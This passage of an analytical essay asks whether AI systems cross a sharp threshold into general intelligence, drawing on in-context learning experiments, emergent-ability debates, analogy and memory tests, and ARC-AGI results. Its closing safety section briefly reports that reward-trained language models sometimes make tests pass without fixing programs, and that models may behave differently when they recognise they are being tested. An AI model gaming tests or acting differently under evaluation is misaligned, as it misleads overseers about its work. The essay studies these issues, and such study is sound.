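Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and Δ*K* is how much more complicated memorising is, on an adjusted scale. The constants *γ* and *α* describe how fast the network learns. Early on, *N* is small and the network relies more on the simpler general method. The left side grows with training, and the network may come to rely more on memorising. If *α* is 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity makes the general stage last four times as long. After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' answers almost perfectly without looking inside the networks. Complexity seemed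 to count less against memorising in larger networks, so they memorised more.

Researchers disagree about whether generality lasts once there are enough tasks. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, small networks above the threshold kept getting closer to the general method throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues used a simpler task about drawing balls from urns and saw networks slowly drift back to memorising, even with many tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives such a return mathematically for a simple model of documents on different topics, where the general stage lasts longer when there are more topics.

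If the drift is real, a network can lose generality by training on the same tasks for too long, so it may cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Someone who watched only the training loss would miss this. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss fell steadily regardless of the number of training tasks, but the loss on new tasks rose when the network trained on few tasks and fell when it trained on many.

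### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

These experiments vary the number of tasks, but most of the public argument about thresholds in AI has been about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted from the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters. The size needed varied between model families, since Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters on the same test.

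The most striking evidence for generality came from MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects including history, law and mathematics. As models grew, they seemed to become capable in many of these subjects at once. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that such jumps may be an artefact of the scoring. Like the creatures with their hundred-step task, a model that improves steadily at each digit of a long sum can seem to jump if the test counts only complete answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token, improve predictably with size.

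Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on tasks with only one step, such as choosing among four options. This is only a partial answer, because multiple choice also has a cut-off. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 24% still gets no credit if it gives a wrong option 26%.

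*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) removed that cut-off. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the probability of the right option still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that every jump was an illusion. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the most abrupt tasks in one large collection still looked abrupt with better scoring.

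Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that combines parts of both views. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of networks in the successful group changed gradually with size.

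Suppose 30% of networks succeed at one size, 60% at the next and 90% at the one after. A company that trains one model of each size might see a failure followed by two successes, and conclude that the middle size was a threshold. Another company might see its first success one size later. Networks with a single layer never succeeded, so there was a real minimum, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

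The same study weakens MMLU as evidence that models gain ability in many subjects at once. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the models again split into two groups. The lower group scored near 0%, worse than guessing, because its models weren't producing valid answers. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the format of a multiple-choice exam. A model that already knows some law and some history will appear to learn both subjects at once when it learns that the answer has to be a letter.

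In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied jumps in ability during the training of the Pythia language models. These models come in several sizes, with ten versions of each size that differ in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a list of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smallest models never learned it, and larger ones usually learned it earlier. In each model that learned it, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

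The researchers then took the copy of the model from just before the jump and made 16 of its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model uses, attend to the same places as they did after the jump. That change alone recovered most of the ability, so nearly everything else it needed was already in place. In an artificial task, the loss itself fell in steps, so the scoring can't explain every jump.

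*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump by using a continuous score, separating easy problems from hard ones, rewording the questions, and looking for internal changes that came before it. Some jumps in single skills survive these checks. A jump in generality would also require many unrelated skills to appear together for a reason other than the exam format.

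### A common factor in model scores

Other researchers have looked for generality by comparing scores across many models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed public models' results on standard tests and found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation. The same year David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, much like the *g* of human psychology. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

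These findings mean that a model's results on a few tests are a good guide to its results on others, but they don't show that any one model is general. For example, suppose three models of increasing size are tested on two subjects with equally hard problems. The small model solves 9% of the problems in the first subject and 1% in the second, the medium one 45% and 5%, and the large one 90% and 10%. The scores in the two subjects are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variation, yet the largest model solves nine times the share of problems in the first subject as in the second.

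The opposite error is also possible, because models can be general without having a common factor. Fifty equally capable, perfectly general models would have none, since there would be no differences between them for it to explain.

A common factor across models may exist only because companies with more computing power and better data improve all their models' abilities at once. It can also hide real specialisation. A similar analysis by Epoch AI in 2025 found a second, smaller pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well at tasks that involve many actions on a computer and relatively badly at vision and mathematics.

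### From toy tasks to frontier models

The thresholds of 94, 8,192 and 16,384 tasks are almost no help in estimating a language model's threshold. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them. Translating French, for example, could count as one task or as a separate task for each kind of document. The structure of the data is less of a problem, since *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition persists when the training tasks share a pattern, though those tasks are still all of one type.

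Size is another problem, because the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied had 410 million parameters, and GPT-3 had more than 400 times as many. Larger networks memorised more in the small experiments, but frontier models also train on far more varied data, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger. No one can afford to train a frontier model 80 times to find out whether one of its abilities appeared by luck.

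The mechanisms seem to carry over to large models better than the numbers do. Researchers found the two-part search for earlier occurrences in large language models before Gibson and colleagues analysed it in a small one. Baherwani and colleagues cite evidence that in-context learning arises within a short window of a language model's training. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model trained only on short programs generated during training, rather than human writing. It learned to reverse strings and add numbers from examples in its input, and got better at predicting text, sound and images. Human culture gives language models most of their knowledge, but apparently a network can acquire some ability to learn without it.

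In-context learning is the best candidate for a threshold in the generality of trained networks, because one mechanism helps with many tasks. Other skills arrive at different times, so even if a model learns each of a thousand skills abruptly, its average performance will rise smoothly. This is why a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes in single abilities, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

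Even in-context learning didn't make models broadly capable all at once. The mechanism can appear in networks with two layers, which can do very little with it. GPT-3 had it and still couldn't tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Google's PaLM, which had three times as many parameters, could, even though its design was similar to the one GPT-3's developers had suspected was at fault. The experiments so far suggest that a network can begin to learn from its input quite suddenly, and that the range of things it can learn this way then grows gradually, in many small jumps.

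## Where narrow optimizers end and pretrained models begin

One way to distinguish pretrained models from narrow optimizers is by whether they can learn a new task from their input, as GPT-3 can and Deep Blue can't. The thresholds proposed for humans suggest other ways. The table applies them to a recommendation ranker, which orders items by its estimate of how likely a user is to click on each; a chess engine, such as Deep Blue or AlphaZero; and one of the best language models of 2026.

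| Proposed human threshold | Recommendation ranker | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | Below | Below, except within chess | Above |
| Capacity | Above | Above | Above for storage, less clearly for use |
| Language | Below | Below | Above, but learned from people |
| Cumulative culture | Below | Partly above, within chess | Partly above, with human help |
| Universality | Below | Below | Disputed |

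Capacity is the only one that puts all three machines on the same side, and it is the human side.

### Analogy tests on language models

A typical ranker works by similarity. It might represent each user and film as a list of numbers and recommend the films that fit the user best. It doesn't have to compare one relation with another to learn that people who watch one heist film tend to watch others. A chess engine deals with relations constantly. In a pin, for example, one piece attacks a second, which can't safely move because a more valuable piece stands behind it. Different pieces can fill each role, but the engine can't recognise a similar arrangement off the chessboard.

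Keith Holyoak, who co-wrote the 2008 case that only humans reason systematically about relations, later tested a language model. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 a version of Raven's matrices made of digits. They had invented the problems themselves, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. In a problem of this kind, the solver has to fill in the last cell:

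| 9 2 | 6 8 | 5 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 5 | 5 2 | 4 8 |
| 7 8 | 4 5 | ? |

The left-hand digits fall by one with each row, and the right-hand digits in every row are 2, 5 and 8 in some order, so the answer is 3 2. Solving the problem requires combining two rules, which Holyoak and his colleagues had predicted no animal would do. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 university students, although the best student got every problem right.

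GPT-3 also beat the students' average on letter puzzles. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, for instance, most people say that *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. But it did clearly worse than students at choosing which of two stories had the same pattern of causes as a third. It could also lose an analogy completely. When given a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress from several directions, GPT-3 answered that a doctor could destroy a tumour with several weak rays. Once the story was no longer in its input, it gave its earlier, worse answer again.

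Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that these methods could not establish that GPT-3 was reasoning about new problems. A good way to check is to make a puzzle look unfamiliar while keeping the reasoning it needs the same. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used alphabets with some letters swapped. People still did well on the simple puzzles, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Moving the empty cell in the digit problems away from the bottom right corner also made the models do much worse but did not affect people. Replacing the digits with other symbols hardly affected either group.

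Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets mainly test counting, because solvers must work out each letter's new position. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it wrote and ran code to find the positions. This is a fair defence of the letter results, although the models Lewis and Mitchell tested could usually say which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet. It doesn't explain why moving an empty cell should affect performance.

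Those models are now several generations old. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave newer ones a version of the matching task used with apes and crows. A model saw two pictures labelled with the same nonsense word, each showing objects in a pattern such as small, large, small. It then had to say which of two more pictures the word also described. One showed new objects in the same pattern, and the other showed the old objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so only 32% and 43% of the time, and usually chose the familiar objects instead, as young children tend to. Asking them to think step by step raised their rates to 83% and 100%.

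The basic task needs only three comparisons, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains: whether the first two items match, whether the second two match, and whether those two answers are the same. A programmer could write a narrow program to do this in one line, so passing does not prove general intelligence. The result is impressive because nobody designed these models for the task.

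### Roles inside a network

Penn and colleagues would still ask whether a model represents a role separately from whatever fills it. Researchers can look for such a separation inside the network. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a three-step process in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. Early layers convert words into abstract variables based on how the words are related, middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and late layers convert that variable back into a word.

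In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on sequences like "cat dog dog, sun moon …", where the answer is "moon" because the second word repeats. If the example had been "cat dog cat", the answer would have been "sun". They then replaced the network's internal pattern for one role with its pattern for the other. A network that relies on roles should switch to the other rule's answer.

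A network trained on only 100 different symbols and two rules switched 5% of the time, even though it solved the ordinary problems well. With 500 symbols or more, it switched nearly always. Keeping 100 symbols but increasing the number of rules to ten raised the rate to 95%. More surprisingly, the type of network hardly mattered. Even plain networks without attention, the part of a transformer that lets it compare words, developed the same signs of using roles.

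Li and Webb's results considerably weaken Holyoak's earlier argument that the human brain must have needed a demanding reorganisation to handle roles, since varied training was enough for their networks to do so. But the networks practised one kind of puzzle intensively, and the experiment doesn't show that an ape's brain could learn the same thing from an ape's experience.

Language models don't show how the first mind came to reason by analogy, either. Webb and colleagues called GPT-3's ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence", since people had already filled its training text with analogies. Holyoak's two positions are therefore compatible, because relational reasoning could have been very hard to evolve and still be fairly easy to learn from those who have it.

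### Memory for more than anyone can use

How general a system is does not depend only on how much information it processes. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and a ranking system may draw on the behaviour of a billion users, but neither was more general than people.

Language models can also take in far more than people can hold in mind. GPT-3 could read about 2,048 tokens at once, and some later models can read a million, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). But *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Chroma Research in which all 18 models did worse as the input grew from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens.

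Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute human intelligence to greater information capacity, could reply that what matters is how much information a mind can use at once. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this with a task that psychologists give to people. Participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter a set number of places back, such as two. Fifteen language models all got worse as that number rose, as people do, even though the whole list remained available to them.

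Most of the models' mistakes came from letters that matched a nearby letter in the wrong place. When the task was to spot letters that matched the one two places back, a typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that had appeared one or three places back, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could identify 95% of those false matches as being in the wrong place, so the models had the information but didn't use it in their answers.

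Gong then partly erased the identity of the irrelevant letters from the models' internal activity, and performance improved in 42 of 43 comparisons. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, now did better at three places back than it had at two before the change. Interference from the irrelevant letters had limited its performance, rather than a lack of space. If something similar is true of apes, we will not learn much about what they can do by counting how many items they can store.

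Capacity in this sense seems to grow smoothly. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested small models on lists that paired names with tasks, and measured how long a list could be before recall fell halfway to guessing. Across 11 models, each doubling of parameters multiplied that length by about 1.8. But size was not the only factor. In a rougher test, the Pythia models stayed between three and six pairs across a 29-fold range of sizes, while a newer model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24.

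A small change in how a model uses its memory can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two sets of results for the same model. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only notes that it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. When software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. At a low reasoning setting, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The model's weights were the same throughout, which means that much of the shortfall with notes alone came from limited memory rather than limited reasoning.

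### Crossing a threshold or inheriting what lies beyond it

A language model can use a word it has just learned in a new sentence, which no ape has been seen to do freely. In that sense it is clearly past the language threshold. It might not meet Berwick and Chomsky's standard, because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers and so can't follow unlimited nesting in a single pass. But people can't do this in their heads either, and both people and models can handle deeper nesting by writing down intermediate steps.

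The more serious objection is that the model got its language from us. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to see these models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that other people have gathered. A model's good sentences would then be no more evidence that it has learned to talk than a library's are.

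Unlike a library, however, a language model can sometimes answer a question that none of its sources answers. Having learned from others doesn't in itself disqualify the model. Children learn the number words from other people, and we still say they can count once they have learned how.

Pretrained models need much more help than children do to acquire language. GPT-3's developers drew on more than 400 billion tokens of text, or roughly 300 billion words. A child who heard ten million words a year would need about 30,000 years to hear that many. Deaf children in Nicaragua even created a language with no adults to learn one from. We can't tell from a model trained on human text whether it would ever have created a language without that text.

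It helps to ask separately whether a system has an ability now and whether it could have acquired that ability if no one else already had it. Pretrained models have language now. Whether they could have acquired it without people who already had it is an open question, but it matters less for predicting what they will do.

The criterion of cumulative culture is harder to apply to a single machine because culture belongs to populations. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so accurate transmission is not an obstacle for any of the three machines. A system meets the criterion if each generation adds improvements that the next can build on.

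AlphaZero had a small-scale form of cumulative culture. Each version learned from games that earlier versions had played, and the improvements accumulated until it was far stronger than any human player. But each network could only get better at one game, so the improvement wasn't open-ended, just as the pigeons' routes can't become shorter than a straight line.

Language models cover many more subjects than narrow optimizers but rely more on people to keep accumulated knowledge from being lost. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that when they trained each model on the output of earlier ones, rare cases gradually disappeared and the text eventually became nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the training mix largely prevented this. A skill degrades in a similar way when each learner copies only what is common and drops the unusual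 details.

Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy also tested whether models could improve on what they had been given. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot is the right choice because its round base can be traced. The models of 2023 were good at saying which objects belong together but worse than people at choosing the teapot.

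That was a reasonable basis for calling them imitators at the time. It is less convincing now that an AI system has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because the people whose text it learned from didn't have the answer. The best models can evidently add to human culture. The cultural theory is more about whether a community of models could keep doing so without people to select the problems and preserve the results.

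### New abstractions

All three machines run on universal computers, but that doesn't make them universal, just as a calculator app can't do everything its phone can. The stronger kind of universality requires forming new abstractions, and Ruthenis doubted in 2023 that language models could form them outside training.

ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good test because each game has its own mechanics. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often noticed correctly what an action did nearby but drew the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole.

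Less than six months after Chollet's report, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything. It also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, which ARC Prize had not expected. It wrote notes in a shorthand it had made up for the game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two coloured parts in order.

Ruthenis could answer that variables and shorthand are old ideas, and that each game may only recombine familiar ones. That would be hard to disprove. But people also make new ideas out of old ones, and if a model can work out an unfamiliar game faster than a person, the distinction between recombining ideas and creating them is no longer much use for predicting its behaviour. By contrast, a chess engine such as MuZero could have learned many such games, but would have needed new training and a huge amount of practice for each.

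Other models' scores suggest a more gradual improvement, although the rise from below 1% to 99.9% looks like a threshold and ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". The table compares the models on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction, and on the new games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 61% | 10% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 3% |
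| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6 | 95% | 99.95% |

The scores for Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the others from its public leaderboard. Models with middling scores on the old puzzles make almost no progress in the games, while those near the top complete nearly all of them. This would be expected if a game has many steps and one wrong idea about the rules can ruin the later ones. Some models may also have had more help with memory than others, so the right-hand column isn't a perfect comparison. Still, several models score well between the extremes, so it is hard to find a single point where a model began to form abstractions.

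### Mixed cases

Rankers, chess engines and language models differ in too many ways at once to show which difference matters. Some less familiar systems separate them.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on 10 million chess games, for which the chess engine Stockfish had supplied about 15 billion evaluations of moves. The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, without searching ahead. Its design was similar to a language model's and it had plenty of data, but it could only play chess.

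The same year, Meta described a recommendation system with 1.5 trillion parameters that learned from long sequences of users' actions. It had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3, so size alone doesn't make a system general either.

Meta's ESM-2 learned by predicting hidden parts of millions of protein sequences, much as a language model learns by predicting words. Although its training data didn't include the proteins' shapes, its internal activity came to reflect which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Biologists can adapt it to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. ESM-2 is clearly a pretrained model, but its generality is limited to proteins.

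*Genomic Next-Token Predictors Are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, can pick up simple patterns from examples in its input and improves with more examples. DNA contains no human language or culture, and a model trained only on short computer programs has shown a similar ability, so learning from the input doesn't require training on human text.

LinkedIn's 360Brew is a language model with 150 billion parameters, further trained on the company's data. It handles more than 30 kinds of ranking and prediction tasks, and staff can give it a new task by describing it in words. Its purpose is ranking, but it has kept some of the flexibility of the model it came from.

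Chess transformers show that a transformer and a large amount of data aren't enough for general ability, and protein models show that pretraining isn't enough either. Both lack breadth, which fits the small experiments in which networks went from memorising to learning when they were given more varied tasks. Language probably matters because people write about almost everything they do, which makes it the broadest source of data available, and because it lets a user state a new task without retraining the model.

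This inference rests on a handful of systems rather than a controlled comparison. Nobody has trained a frontier-sized model on equally varied data with no language in it, which would be needed to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of language. But if breadth accounts for most of the difference between narrow optimizers and pretrained models, the change from one to the other should be gradual, because breadth varies by degree. ESM-2 and 360Brew fall roughly where one would expect the middle of that range to be.

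### Whether current models are general

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that the best language models already have general intelligence, which they define as ability in many fields (breadth) and strong performance in each (depth). According to Johnson, writing for their university, they weigh three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, where people in one experiment took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as solving olympiad problems, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which we don't demand of individual people. They thought that models had reached the first two.

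Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. People clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, so one can classify a system by which it resembles more.

Many of the objections concern their reliance on behaviour. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a table listing a good reply to every possible message would behave intelligently without being intelligent. He is right about the definition, but no real model could be such a table. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model that replies well to messages nobody has sent before must be using a method that takes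 less storage than looking them up.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their Nature reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that success on tests isn't general intelligence. Companies train models to do well on tests, and the models can then fail in real situations that are only slightly different. The paper also cites an experiment in which models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched people's, but they gave confident answers where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

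They make a good point about test scores. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't cover, and we rely on that connection without noticing it, but it may not hold for a machine. Their dismissal of AI's mathematical results is less convincing now. They described these as rapid searches through existing techniques, sometimes applied to problems that had stayed unsolved because few people had tried them, but that description doesn't fit Navier–Stokes.

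In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think both sides expect machines to be more like us than they are. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They deny that it can be placed on a single scale, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them. They call AI's intelligence "strange" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Neither a bizarre failure nor a high IQ test score is therefore enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

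Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is no sharp break between narrow and general. They are probably right, but some comparisons are well founded even without a neutral scale. Suppose a language model solves 60% of the problems in every field, while a chess engine solves all the chess problems and no others. The engine scores higher only if chess counts for more than 60% of the total. Almost nobody would weight chess that heavily, so we can say with confidence that the language model is more general. Comparing a language model with a person is much harder, because each is better at many things and reasonable weightings will give different results.

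This also explains why new results rarely settle the dispute. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that all minds have to some extent, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities tied to particular settings. When larger models improve on many tests together, realists see progress towards a single general ability, while pluralists see many separate improvements.

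In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan pointed to a different division, a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but it can't easily check whether a company has the right strategy. This gap exists within the abilities of a single model. The best language models share their strength on verifiable tasks with AlphaZero, which became superhuman in a game where every attempt ends in a clear result. ARC-AGI-3 is verifiable too, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's success on it as proof of general intelligence.

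### Which systems count as agents

A chatbot that answers questions can be very general without acting on its own. Chen and colleagues compare such models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone consulted it, and deny that intelligence requires autonomy. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objected that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when its situation changes. Even if Conner is right about the meaning of "general intelligence", generality and agency are worth describing separately, because existing systems combine them in different ways.

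Alan Chan and colleagues did this for agency in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They treat it as a matter of degree, and say that a system is more of an agent if it can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world without a person in between, acts as if pursuing an objective, and plans far ahead. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use four somewhat different dimensions: autonomy, the power to affect the environment, the complexity of goals, and generality. A rough attempt to apply their scheme might look like this:

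| System | Autonomy | Effect on the world | Complexity of goals | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation ranker | High | High | Low | Low |
| Chess engine | High during a game | Very low | Medium | Low |
| Chatbot | Low | Mostly through its users | Medium | High |
| Language model working as a coding agent | Medium to high | High | High | High |

On this scheme, the ranker is far narrower than the chatbot but more of an agent in two respects. Nobody approves each of its choices, and together those choices influence what very many people see. A regulator who assumed that only general systems can be agents would overlook it. The chatbot and the coding agent may even be the same model with different tools, so a label for the model would leave out most of the difference between them.

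A law may need a definite cut-off even if general intelligence has no natural threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines provisionally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess model trained with the same amount of computing would not qualify. This is a sensible rule of thumb for deciding which models to regulate, but it doesn't establish when machines became general.

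### Carrying safety evidence across the line

If the line were sharp, safety research on narrow systems might reveal little about general ones. If it is gradual, some findings should carry over, depending on what caused them.

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Similarly, language models trained by reward sometimes make a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In both cases, the reward is based on a measure that doesn't quite match what the designer wanted, which can cause problems however general the system is.

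Other risks need abilities that narrow systems don't have. A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. No chess engine has done this, because a chess engine cannot represent the fact that it is being tested, so the record of chess engines is no reason to expect that language models won't do it.

Evidence from one size of a model can fail to apply to another size of the same model. In Minegishi and colleagues' matching task, the two smallest InternVL3 models chose at random. The next size up chose the relational match only 29% of the time, because it had learned a bias toward familiar objects. From that trend, one would have expected larger models to do still worse, but the largest chose the relational match every time. If the task had tested for a dangerous preference instead of matching shapes, the smaller models' results would have been misleading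 about the largest model.

Gong's results are more encouraging. The parts of the network that did the memory task changed as models grew 200-fold, but interference remained the main cause of the models' errors. So a safety researcher has better grounds for extending a finding to a larger or more general model if its cause is known and still present there. A trend in behaviour alone is much weaker evidence, even if it has held across several successive model sizes.
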